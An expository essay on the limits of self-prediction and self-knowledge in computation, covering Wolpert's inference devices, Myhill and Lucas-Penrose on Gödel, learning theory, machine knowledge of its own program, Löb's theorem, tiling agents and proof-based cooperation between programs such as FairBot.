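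The machine could copy the positions of the switches into three bits of its memory. If the copying never failed, the state of its memory would determine the state of the whole room. But Breuer's theorem covers all possible states, including those in which the copying failed, and the memory can be in the same state whether or not it did. The theorem thus assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same. It does not imply that an observer must be wrong about the system's actual state.

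Even an isolated machine cannot fully record the state of its own memory if it needs some of that memory for other work. A machine with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If it reserves one bit for other work, the other nine can hold only 512 different records, too few to give each state its own. MacKay gave a similar example of a device that lets people watch their own brains. It could show them everything except the part processing the picture.

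This is consistent with Kleene's theorem, which lets a program have its own complete text. The text is a single fixed object that a programmer can compress to fit inside the program, whereas Breuer's observer would need a different record for each state the system might be in.

Wolpert's theorems apply to what he calls inference devices, regardless of their memory or speed. These can be computers, measuring instruments or people with notebooks. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on U. One gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it must answer, and the other gives its answer, which is always yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

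Every device has some yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer, and the simplest example is its own answer. To infer its own answer, the device would need a setup for answering "Is your answer yes?" correctly and a setup for answering "Is your answer no?" correctly. Either answer to the first question is correct, but either answer to the second is wrong, so no setup can work for the second.

Wolpert applies this to Laplace's idea that one could calculate the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will display yes or no at a certain time. The laws of physics carry each state of the universe in which it displays yes forward to a later state, and these later states form a group. The computer must answer whether the universe will be outside this group at the later time. If it displays yes, the universe will be inside the group, and if it displays no, the universe will be outside.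 The computer is wrong either way, and more time, more computing power or a program that contained the correct answer would not help.

The same argument applies to questions about the past when, as in Wolpert's examples, the question is about the answer that the device is giving. That answer can never come after the thing it describes. A machine can still safely simulate its own earlier behaviour, so in the afternoon it can correctly answer a question about what it did at noon.

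Wolpert's definition is also stricter than ordinary correct prediction. A machine that displays "My answer is yes" is right about its own output, but this does not count as inference, because the machine could not have answered the opposite question correctly. Wolpert defends the requirement by arguing that a scientist who has really observed something could answer any yes-or-no question about the result. That makes sense for observations of the outside world, but it is less clear why a machine should have to meet the requirement to predict itself, since it may only need to be right about what it will do.

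Similarly, two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. If they could, one device would have a setup that guarantees it gives the same answer as the other, and the other would have a setup that guarantees it gives the opposite answer. When both setups occur together, the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can both control another's setup and infer its answers. He compares a strong inference device to a universal Turing machine. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent.

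These theorems still allow two machines to predict each other correctly. If both answer yes on even days of the month and no on odd days, each can use its own answer as a prediction of the other's and be right every day. They don't infer each other in Wolpert's sense, because neither has a setup that makes its answer the opposite of the other's.

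## Why did Myhill call the theorems of Church and Gödel psychological laws?

The logician John Myhill called these theorems psychological laws because he thought at the time that people are essentially computable. If they are, the limits that the theorems place on programs also apply to people. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later argued from Gödel's theorem to the opposite conclusion, that human minds are not machines. Both conclusions depend on a premise about people that is not part of the theorems.

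### Three classes of ideas

In *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, Myhill (1952) divided ideas into effective, constructive and prospective classes, according to what a procedure can do with an idea. Each class has a counterpart in computability theory.

| Class | What a procedure can do | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Decide whether any given thing falls under the idea | A set with a computable membership test | Prime numbers |
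| Constructive | Generate everything that falls under the idea | A set that a program can list | Theorems of first-order logic |
| Prospective | Neither | A set that no program can list | True sentences of arithmetic |

A program can test whether 91 is prime by trying smaller divisors, and it will find that 91 is 7 × 13. Another program can list the theorems of first-order logic by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but Church proved that no program can decide, for every formula, whether it is a theorem. No program can even list all the true sentences of arithmetic without also listing false ones.

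Myhill also applied the third class outside mathematics. He thought beauty was prospective, so that no set of rules for making art could produce every beautiful work and nothing ugly.

Myhill also warned against reading the theorems as a failure of the law that every proposition is either true or false. Gödel and Church originally proved them for systems in which "p or not p" is provable for every proposition p. Such a system can prove "p or not p" while proving neither p nor its negation. The theorems limit what a procedure can establish, which is why they might look like facts about whoever follows the procedure.

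### From procedures to people

Case quotes Myhill's view that "the theorems of Church and Gödel are psychological laws". Myhill added that the psychologist E. H. Galanter had described them in conversation as "the only known psychological laws comparable in exactitude with the laws of physics". (Case places the passage on page 149, which must be a slip, as Myhill's article runs from page 165 to page 198.)

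The step from programs to people goes roughly as follows:

1. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else.
2. Anything that a person could list, given unlimited time, a program could list too.
3. Therefore, no person could list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else.

The first line is a theorem and the second is a claim about human beings. The same distinction applies to Leonhard Euler's proof, from the 1730s, that no walk crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. The proof perfectly predicts what walkers there will fail to do, provided that they stay on land and bridges, but someone who also swam across the river could succeed. The exactness that impressed Galanter comes from the mathematics, which can't show that people will keep to land and bridges.

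The mention of unlimited time also matters, because a person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, and some program gives the same ones by storing them in a table. So no record of anyone's answers could show that person doing something no program can do, and support for the second line has to come from something else. An ordinary psychological law, such as that people forget a list of words quickly at first and then more slowly, is much less exact, but an experimenter can test it in an afternoon.

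Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, looks for that support in physics. He argues that scientific laws, including those of quantum mechanics, are algorithmic, and that the expected behaviour of the world is therefore algorithmic, even if its exact behaviour isn't. The same would then hold for communities of scientists over time. The word "expected" allows for chance. Endless coin tosses almost certainly produce a sequence that no program computes, though a program can compute their probabilities. This kind of chance wouldn't help anyone list the truths of arithmetic, because Karel de Leeuw and three colleagues proved in 1956 that a machine tossing fair coins has zero probability of listing a particular set of numbers unless an ordinary program can list it.

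Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, makes two objections to inferring that the mind is mechanical because everything in nature is. The first is that the inference assumes the mind is among the phenomena that science has to explain. The second is that the inference is too easy, because it provides neither a theory of how the mind works nor a machine that simulates one. The first objection seems less serious for Case, who needs only a claim about behaviour, such as what scientists write down. The second is fair, but Myhill's step requires only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone can describe it.

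When Case got to know Myhill many years later and raised the premise that people are essentially algorithmic mechanisms, Myhill no longer favoured it. Without that premise, the theorems still limit programs but are not laws about people.

Other philosophers had objected much earlier. Václav Beneš replied in *On Some Alleged Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic* (1953), and Myhill responded with *Retort to Mr. Benes* (1954). N. L. Wilson discussed the matter in *Psychologism, Logic, and Mr. Myhill* (1964). Psychologism is the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl had attacked it, arguing that those laws would hold even if everyone reasoned badly.

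Calling Church's theorem a psychological law is psychologism if it means that the theorem describes minds the way the law of forgetting does, because Church's proof is about formulas and functions, and no discovery about the brain could refute it. But the charge is unfair if the law is the theorem combined with the premise about people. A guide in Königsberg who tells visitors that they will never complete the walk is likewise using geometry to predict what people will do, without confusing geometry with psychology.

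### Productive and creative sets

For some prospective ideas, a program can find an example missing from any attempted list. We number the programs and let Wᵢ be the set of numbers on which program i halts. A program can list Wᵢ by running program i on all numbers in parallel, and every set that a program can list is Wᵢ for some i. A set A is productive if there is a computable function f such that, whenever Wᵢ contains only members of A, f(i) is a member of A that is not in Wᵢ.

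The simplest example is the set D of programs that do not halt when given their own number. Here f(i) is just i:

1. Suppose that Wᵢ contains only members of D.
2. If program i halted on i, then i would be in Wᵢ, and therefore in D.
3. But being in D means that program i does not halt on i, which is a contradiction.
4. So program i does not halt on i. It is in D, and Wᵢ leaves it out.

The encyclopedia article *Creative and productive sets* notes that the truths of arithmetic are productive too. Given a program that lists only truths, f constructs a true sentence that is not on the list, much as Gödel constructed G. Adding that sentence gives a new list, to which f applies again. A program can extend its list this way forever without completing it.

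A set is creative if a program can list it and its complement is productive. One example is K, the set of programs that halt on their own number, since its complement is D. Another is the set of theorems of any consistent formal system that can handle addition and multiplication. Emil Post introduced the term in 1944 and concluded that mathematical thinking must remain creative.

Myhill proved in 1955 that a computable renumbering of the whole numbers can turn any creative set into any other. So telling theorems from non-theorems and telling which programs halt are the same problem under different numberings.

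### Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, quotes the argument at length. Its main steps are these:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, and what it can produce corresponds to the system's theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
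3. Any rational being can follow Gödel's proof and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine can't, and no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

Lucas called the Gödel sentence "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine". Whenever someone proposed a particular machine as a model of him, he would find that machine's own Gödel sentence, so he didn't need a single sentence that defeats every machine. In books published in 1989 and 1994, Penrose similarly argued that consciousness plays a non-algorithmic part in mathematical judgement. Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, states the thesis more narrowly, as the claim that no program that searches for proofs can achieve everything that mathematicians can achieve by mathematical reasoning.

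Case points out that nobody seems to argue that some people can list the truths of arithmetic or solve the halting problem. The arguments rely on a weaker ability, producing a counterexample to any proposed list. But the computable function f does the same thing. Someone who boasts of this ability is therefore saying, in Case's paraphrase, "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine."

In the series of theorem provers described earlier, each machine has an extra axiom stating that the previous machine's axioms are consistent. Each can prove its predecessor's Gödel sentence, but it is still a machine. Lucas could find the Gödel sentence of any machine in the series, but so could the next machine. To show that he is not a machine, Lucas would have to recognise the truth of the Gödel sentence of whichever program he is supposed to be, and having f is not enough for that.

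He also needs to know that the program is consistent. Putnam made this objection before Lucas published, as Salmon explains. Gödel's proof establishes that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. The human mathematician has an advantage only if he knows that the system is consistent, and its being consistent doesn't guarantee that he knows it.

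Mathematicians can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. In the 1890s Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system of the usual kind proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is false because it has a proof. A mathematician who accepted the Gödel sentence of every system that looked sound would therefore have accepted a false one for Frege's system.

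Lucas's argument is stronger for simple systems. Salmon allows that mathematicians may know with certainty that some simple systems are consistent, and may in that sense see that the Gödel sentences of those systems are true. But a system that captured everything people could ever prove would be much stronger, and its consistency might be far from obvious. In reply to Lucas, Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that people might not even recognise such a system as a description of themselves.

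Holub (2020) says in *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic* that logicians have unanimously refuted the argument, yet the dispute has continued. Holub suggests that the argument's defenders really want to establish that there is always a gap between what people mean and how they formulate it. Kashtan quotes Stewart Shapiro, who thinks instead that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for Gödel's theorem to undermine. Kashtan points out that this is little comfort to mechanists, who want their view to be right, not vague. It doesn't help Myhill's 1952 position either, because an exact law about people would need an equally precise account of what a person with unlimited time could do.

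### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture in 1951. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human could ever solve. He added that both might be true. Salmon reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some finite rule produces all the mathematics that people can know with mathematical certainty, and nothing else.
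2. If people could know with this certainty that everything the rule produces is true, they could also know that the rule is consistent.
3. The statement that the rule is consistent can be translated into pure mathematics. By Gödel's second theorem, the rule does not produce it.
4. But the rule was supposed to produce everything that people can know with certainty, so they cannot know that everything it produces is true.

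On this supposition, in Gödel's words, the mind would be a machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". He explained that people might still understand the machine's physical workings completely, and might come to trust it from long experience, but they could never prove that it always leads to correct results, or even to consistent ones. By Kleene's theorem, a machine can have its own complete program, but a proof that the program is correct or consistent would be a further kind of self-knowledge.

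The philosopher George Boolos thought that even this conclusion went beyond the theorems, because it is unclear what it means for a mind to be equivalent to a machine. He accepted the narrower conclusion that if a program prints exactly the sentences a mind can prove, and the mind can understand statements about whole-number equations, then there is a truth the mind can understand but not prove.

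Salmon finds Boolos's version disappointing because it concerns only which sentences come out, and would apply equally to "a room full of monkeys at typewriters" whose output happened to match the program's. He thinks that Gödel's conclusion about human certainty is reasonably secure, and that one can reach a similar conclusion without mentioning machines. Boolos's version is probably the safest form of the law that Myhill wanted, but it is hardly a psychological law, since it doesn't distinguish mathematicians from monkeys that happen to produce the same output.

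Gödel's either-or also helps explain how Myhill and Lucas reached opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. If people are equivalent to a consistent program, they cannot prove that program's Gödel sentence. Myhill accepted the equivalence, and with it a limit on what people can prove. Lucas held that people can prove the sentence, so he denied that they are equivalent to such a program.

### Learning, unlearning and relearning

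Case believes that people are essentially algorithmic and has spent much of his career working out what this would imply about learning. He compares the assumption to a conservation law. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines without anyone examining each design, and computability similarly limits what is cognitively possible. The theorem that two learnable classes can have an unlearnable union is one such limit.

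Another is about Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. A learner that always guesses 0s for the inputs it hasn't seen can identify every function that is 1 on finitely many inputs and 0 everywhere else. But Efim Kinber proved that no computable learner can do this if the programs it settles on must also be close to the smallest possible size, no matter which computable function is fixed to set how close. So if scientists are computable, insisting on near-minimal theories would stop them from learning some very simple things.

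Case's best example for psychology is U-shaped learning, in which a learner acquires a correct behaviour, loses it and then recovers it. English-speaking children often say "spoke" at first, then "speaked", then "spoke" again. Similar patterns occur as children learn that changing an object's shape doesn't change its weight. Psychologists mostly ask how this happens, for example whether the child is using general rules or a table of exceptions. Case asked whether a learner could always avoid it, or whether some things can be learned only by abandoning a behaviour and returning to it.

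He used a model of language learning that Gold introduced in the 1960s. A language is a set of sentences, coded as numbers, and a grammar is a program that lists them. The learner sees every sentence of the language in some order, possibly with repetitions, but nobody tells it which sentences are outside the language. After each sentence it names a grammar.

A learner can learn every finite language by guessing that the language consists of the sentences seen so far. But no learner that succeeds on all finite languages can also learn an infinite one. A teacher could repeat the first sentence of the infinite language until the learner guesses that it is the whole language, then add the second until the learner guesses those two, and so on. The learner would keep changing its guess forever. This argument never assumes that the learner is computable, so the limit would apply to human minds even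 if Lucas were right that they are not machines. Case notes that proofs about language learning use more than computability, and here the limit comes entirely from the data.

Computability does matter when the languages are harder to list. One example is the family of languages that each consist of K, the set of programs that halt on their own number, plus one number x, which may already be in K. A learner can always name a grammar for K plus all the numbers it has seen. Once x has appeared, every grammar it names is correct, though the grammars keep getting longer.

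No computable learner can settle on a single correct grammar for each of these languages. K itself is in the family, so some finite sequence of data must lead the learner to a grammar for K that it keeps no matter which members of K follow. Otherwise, a teacher could present K in an order that kept the learner changing forever. Suppose we then add a number x to that sequence, followed by members of K. The learner never changes its grammar if x is in K, but some continuation must make it change if x is not. A program could therefore list everything outside K by searching for such changes. But the numbers outside K form the productive set D, which no program can list.

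A standard between these two lets a learner end up alternating among a limited number of correct grammars. Raising the limit by one always makes more families of languages learnable. Case and three co-authors determined when such learners need to be U-shaped, which means naming a grammar for the right language, then one for a wrong language, and later one for the right language again. Switching between two correct grammars doesn't make a learner U-shaped.

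| Correct grammars the learner may end up using | Do some families require U-shaped learning? |
|---|---|
| One | No |
| At most two | Yes, unless the learner may use infinitely many instead |
| At most three | Yes, even if the learner may use infinitely many instead |
| Infinitely many | Yes |

If children eventually settle on one grammar, computability does not require them to go through a phase of saying "speaked". Any family of languages they can learn this way can also be learned without ever abandoning a correct grammar. Abandoning one might still make learning faster or easier, since the theorem concerns only whether learning is possible. If children instead end up using several equivalent grammars, some families can be learned only by abandoning a correct grammar and later returning to one, but nobody has shown that human languages form such a family. Case accepts that the model is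 a limited picture of how children learn, and it deals with whole languages, while the evidence is often about single verbs. He leaves it to cognitive scientists to find out whether anything people must learn to survive and compete requires U-shaped learning.

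## What can a machine prove about its own program or another's?

In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical in the idea of "a machine that knows its own program completely". *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) takes the question from an account by the logician Hao Wang. Kleene's theorem shows that a machine can have the complete text of its own program, but Gödel asked about knowing it. Logicians have since found that a machine which knows only truths can know which program it is or know that everything it knows is true, but not both.

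### Being a machine without knowing which one

Part of this answer came out of the dispute over Lucas's argument that minds are not machines. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, which first appeared in 1967, accepts for the sake of argument that Lucas can prove only truths. Suppose, then, that some program has these properties:

1. Lucas can prove that the program's output includes basic arithmetic.
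2. Lucas can prove that everything in its output follows from things he can prove.
3. Its output includes everything that follows from things he can prove.

Lucas can prove that his proofs never lead to a contradiction, since they establish only truths. So by property 2, he can prove that the program is consistent. By property 3, the program's output includes this statement, and the program must then be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. But its output follows from truths, so it can't be inconsistent.

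Lucas would give up property 3 and conclude that he can prove more than any program. Benacerraf replied that property 1 or 2 could fail instead. Lucas might be a machine whose program is so complicated that he can't find out what it is.

The argument requires Lucas to have the machine's program. If he had only the machine, in a sealed box, he might watch its output for years without being able to reconstruct the program or its Gödel sentence. The argument does not require him to recognise the program as his own. If he is a machine, the same limit applies to any other machine that runs his program.

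Lucas objected that Benacerraf claimed to be some machine yet could show, for each particular machine, that he was not that one. Horsten answers that being unable to prove that you are program 17 is different from being able to prove that you aren't. Penrose accepted that Benacerraf's possibility was consistent but thought it very unlikely, because mathematical arguments are built from simple, obvious steps. Horsten suggests that a person could know the program that lists every sentence they use as an axiom without knowing that all those sentences are true.

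If Horsten is right, psychologists could have the complete program for our mathematical reasoning, and the only thing they could not do, as Gödel thought, is prove that it never goes wrong. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the argument. One person who heard it from Benacerraf concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible. Gaifman concludes more mildly that if a computer simulates all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works, and compares this with Donald Davidson's view that psychology must remain imprecise.

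### What it costs a machine to know its program

In 1986 the logician William Reinhardt made these claims exact enough to prove or refute. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a simplified version. Imagine asking a machine to list everything it knows, in the language of arithmetic with one extra symbol K, where K(φ) means "I know φ". A machine knows a sentence, in this sense, if the sentence is on its list, so the theory applies to machines without any consciousness. Alexander assumes the following:

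- The list includes the axioms of arithmetic and the tautologies of logic. If it includes φ and "if φ then ψ", it also includes ψ.
- The machine knows that its list has these features.
- Everything on the list is true. Alexander calls such a machine factive.

A machine knows that it is factive if its list includes "if I know φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. It knows its own program if, for some number e, its list includes "I know φ exactly when program e lists φ" for every φ.

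Suppose that a machine knows both. Gödel's method provides a sentence φ that is provably equivalent to "program e never lists φ". Then:

1. If φ were false, program e would list φ, so the machine would know φ. But whatever the machine knows is true, so φ would be true. Therefore φ is true.
2. Step 1 relies on arithmetic, on the machine's program being e, and on the machine being factive. The machine knows all of these, so it can reach the same conclusion, and φ is on its list.
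3. Program e therefore lists φ, which makes φ false and contradicts step 1.

The contradiction arises at step 2. If a machine is factive but doesn't know that it is, it can't repeat step 1, so φ is a truth that it never lists. A machine that doesn't know its own program can't infer "I know φ" from "program e lists φ".

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a machine that knows its own program and is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. For any number n, take the axioms of arithmetic, suitable axioms about knowledge that leave out factivity, and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n lists. A program can list everything that follows from these axioms. By the recursion theorem, for some n, program n lists exactly what follows from the axioms that mention n. The statement about program n is then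 true, as are the other axioms, so everything program n lists is true.

We can prove this from outside, but the machine can't. It can't even know that it never lists 0 = 1, because for a machine that knows its program, this would amount to proving its own consistency. Adding "whatever I know is true" to the axioms wouldn't help, because by the argument above, the axioms would contradict each other and the machine would list every sentence, including the false ones.

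Reinhardt had also conjectured that a machine could know that it is factive and that it has some program, without knowing which. This conjecture is an exact version of Benacerraf's possibility. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000 using deep results about infinite ordinal numbers. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's proof was much harder than constructing a machine that knows its program because his machines also had to know that they were factive.

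| What a factive machine knows about itself | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| It is factive and has some program | Yes (Carlson) |
| It has program e | Yes (Alexander) |
| It is factive and has program e | No (Reinhardt) |

Aldini, Fano and Graziani define a machine that knows both its program and its factivity in one specific case, but the general result stands.

A machine that knows its own program can't also know that it is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true, although its answers are no less accurate for that. This may seem strange, because, as Reinhardt remarked, we know that what we know is true, since otherwise we wouldn't call it knowledge.

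Horsten raises a more technical worry, that the language cannot express a general claim such as "there are sentences I will never know" because K is a symbol that attaches to a sentence. Expressing it would require a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences. Gödel's method would then produce the sentence "I do not know this sentence", and the three-step argument would give a contradiction without mentioning any program. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox of the knower in 1960, and Myhill found it at about the same time.

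The paradox helps explain what knowledge of the program contributes to Alexander's proof. K alone doesn't let a sentence refer to whether the machine knows that same sentence. But "program e lists φ" is a statement of arithmetic, and arithmetic does let a sentence refer to whether e lists it. Horsten expects Reinhardt's impossibility result to survive if knowledge is treated as a predicate, but he regards it as completely open whether Carlson's result would. Gödel thought that no argument of this kind could be conclusive until logicians had solved the paradoxes about concepts such as "proof".

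### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let P be any sentence. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The hypothesis looks like a modest statement of confidence, that a proof of P could be relied on. But T can express this confidence only about sentences that it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

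1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T also proves "if P is false, T does not prove P".
2. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom that P is false. T′ proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T could prove P by contradiction. T′ can verify this, so it proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. Adding "P is false" to T therefore produces a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

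A diagonal argument also gives a direct proof. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and combining the two gives a proof of P. By the hypothesis, P is therefore true. This reasoning establishes "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L, and T can carry it out. So T proves L, and hence P.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a proof". Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "this sentence has no proof", is true but unprovable in a consistent system. Henkin's sentence might have been either true and provable or false and unprovable, since neither would be a contradiction. But "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" follows directly from what Henkin's sentence means, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable.

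Löb's theorem gives another proof that a machine can't know both its own program and that everything it knows is true. Such a machine would know "if program e lists P, then P" for every sentence P, so it would list every sentence, including false ones such as 0 = 1. The philosopher Schwarz applies the theorem to the beliefs of any mechanical mind, provided that a program can list them and they are consistent with arithmetic. If those beliefs imply "if A follows from these beliefs, then A is true", they already imply A.

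### Trusting an equal successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered what this means for a machine that builds its own successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their 2013 paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats.

Suppose a parent machine acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a child that follows the same rule. The parent can prove that if the child takes some action b, then T proves that b is safe. To approve the child, the parent has to conclude from this that b really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T allows this step only if it already proves that b is safe. The parent would therefore have to check in advance every action the child might take, but the usual reason to build a capable child is to handle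 situations the parent hasn't worked through.

The same problem arises for a machine that relies on its own earlier work. If its notes record only that T proves a theorem, the machine can't use a general rule of T to infer that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again.

The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. A machine that uses T₅ can trust a child that uses T₄, and that child can trust one that uses T₃. But each generation is weaker than the last, and the machine that uses T₀ can't approve a child of this kind. In Myhill's line of theorem provers, each machine is stronger than the one before, but a parent can't prove the axiom added to its child. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle to trusting more powerful reasoning systems.

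Alexander found a similar pattern in infinite families of machines that know about each other. The machines are ranked, and a program must be able to list the ranking. If the ranking has no infinite descending chain, every machine can know the exact program of every machine, including itself, and also know that all the machines ranked below it are factive. If the ranking has such a chain, no such family exists, at least when the machines also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

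The obstacle arises only if the parent demands a proof that covers every possible action. A parent can still prove that a child is safe if the child chooses from a fixed list of actions that the parent has already checked. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic without a proof, within arithmetic, that it is consistent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

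### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

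When players are programs that can read each other's text, a pair of programs is a program equilibrium, a concept due to Moshe Tennenholtz, if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. A simple example uses a program that cooperates only if its opponent's text is identical to its own. It can make this comparison because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text. Two copies cooperate, and if either player submits a different program, the remaining copy defects. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes them both defect.

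A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another, as with program d, and neither program ever acts.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

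Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Write □A for "arithmetic proves A". The derivation, all of which arithmetic can carry out, is short:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. Therefore, if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
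3. □(A and B) implies □A and □B, since a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A and B.

So both programs find their proofs and cooperate. This is a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also explains. If one player replaced FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot would defect too, and the player who switched would get 1 instead of 2.

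Proof succeeds here partly because a proof about a run can be much shorter than the run. To make sure it always stops, a program could search for a proof only among texts of up to a million characters. Even with two symbols, there are more than 2 to the power of a million such texts, so simulating the search would take far too long. The proof of cooperation avoids going through them by using the general fact that if a short enough proof exists, both programs will find it. Barasz and colleagues note that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length still guarantees cooperation if the limit is high enough.

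The other reason is that FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects by default if there are none. Two players that match each other could both cooperate or both defect, and simulation never settles which. FairBot's rule settles it in favour of cooperation. If two programs instead defected only when there was a proof that the other would defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would show that both defect.

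A program can predict its own output in this way too. Let p search all proofs up to some large limit for a proof that p outputs 1, then output 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. By Löb's theorem for limited proofs, it finds one. Suppose instead that p outputs 0 if it finds a proof that it outputs 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. If arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof within the limit, so p outputs 1. A longer proof, which traces the entire failed search, shows that p outputs 1, but it exceeds the limit of p's search.

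FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or formal systems. One might use arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the other arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. They still cooperate because both systems include ordinary arithmetic, which is enough for the derivation.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof it uses a stronger system, with an axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom when its opponent is FairBot, which defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that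 the defector will cooperate. Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Only PrudentBot defects | Both defect |

No program does best against every opponent, since for any program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate. The programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and their proof searches may take far too long to be practical.

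Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead a program to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent can find a proof of P, it takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so an agent with enough time to search takes the $5.

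The reasoning contains no logical error, but the agent treats "if I take the 10, I get 0" as information about what would happen if it took the 10. The statement is true only because the agent won't take the 10.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

These examples are proofs about particular programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general method works for all programs. His theorem covers any property that depends only on the function a program computes, such as always returning 0 or halting on input 7. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

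The recursion theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose that a tester always answered correctly, and choose a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it. Write a program r that does the following:

1. Construct the text of r and run the tester on it.
2. If the answer is that r has the property, run b on the input.
3. If the answer is that r lacks the property, run a on the input.

If the tester classifies r as having the property, r computes the same function as b and so lacks it. If the tester classifies r as lacking the property, r computes the same function as a and so has it, which means the tester is wrong in both cases.

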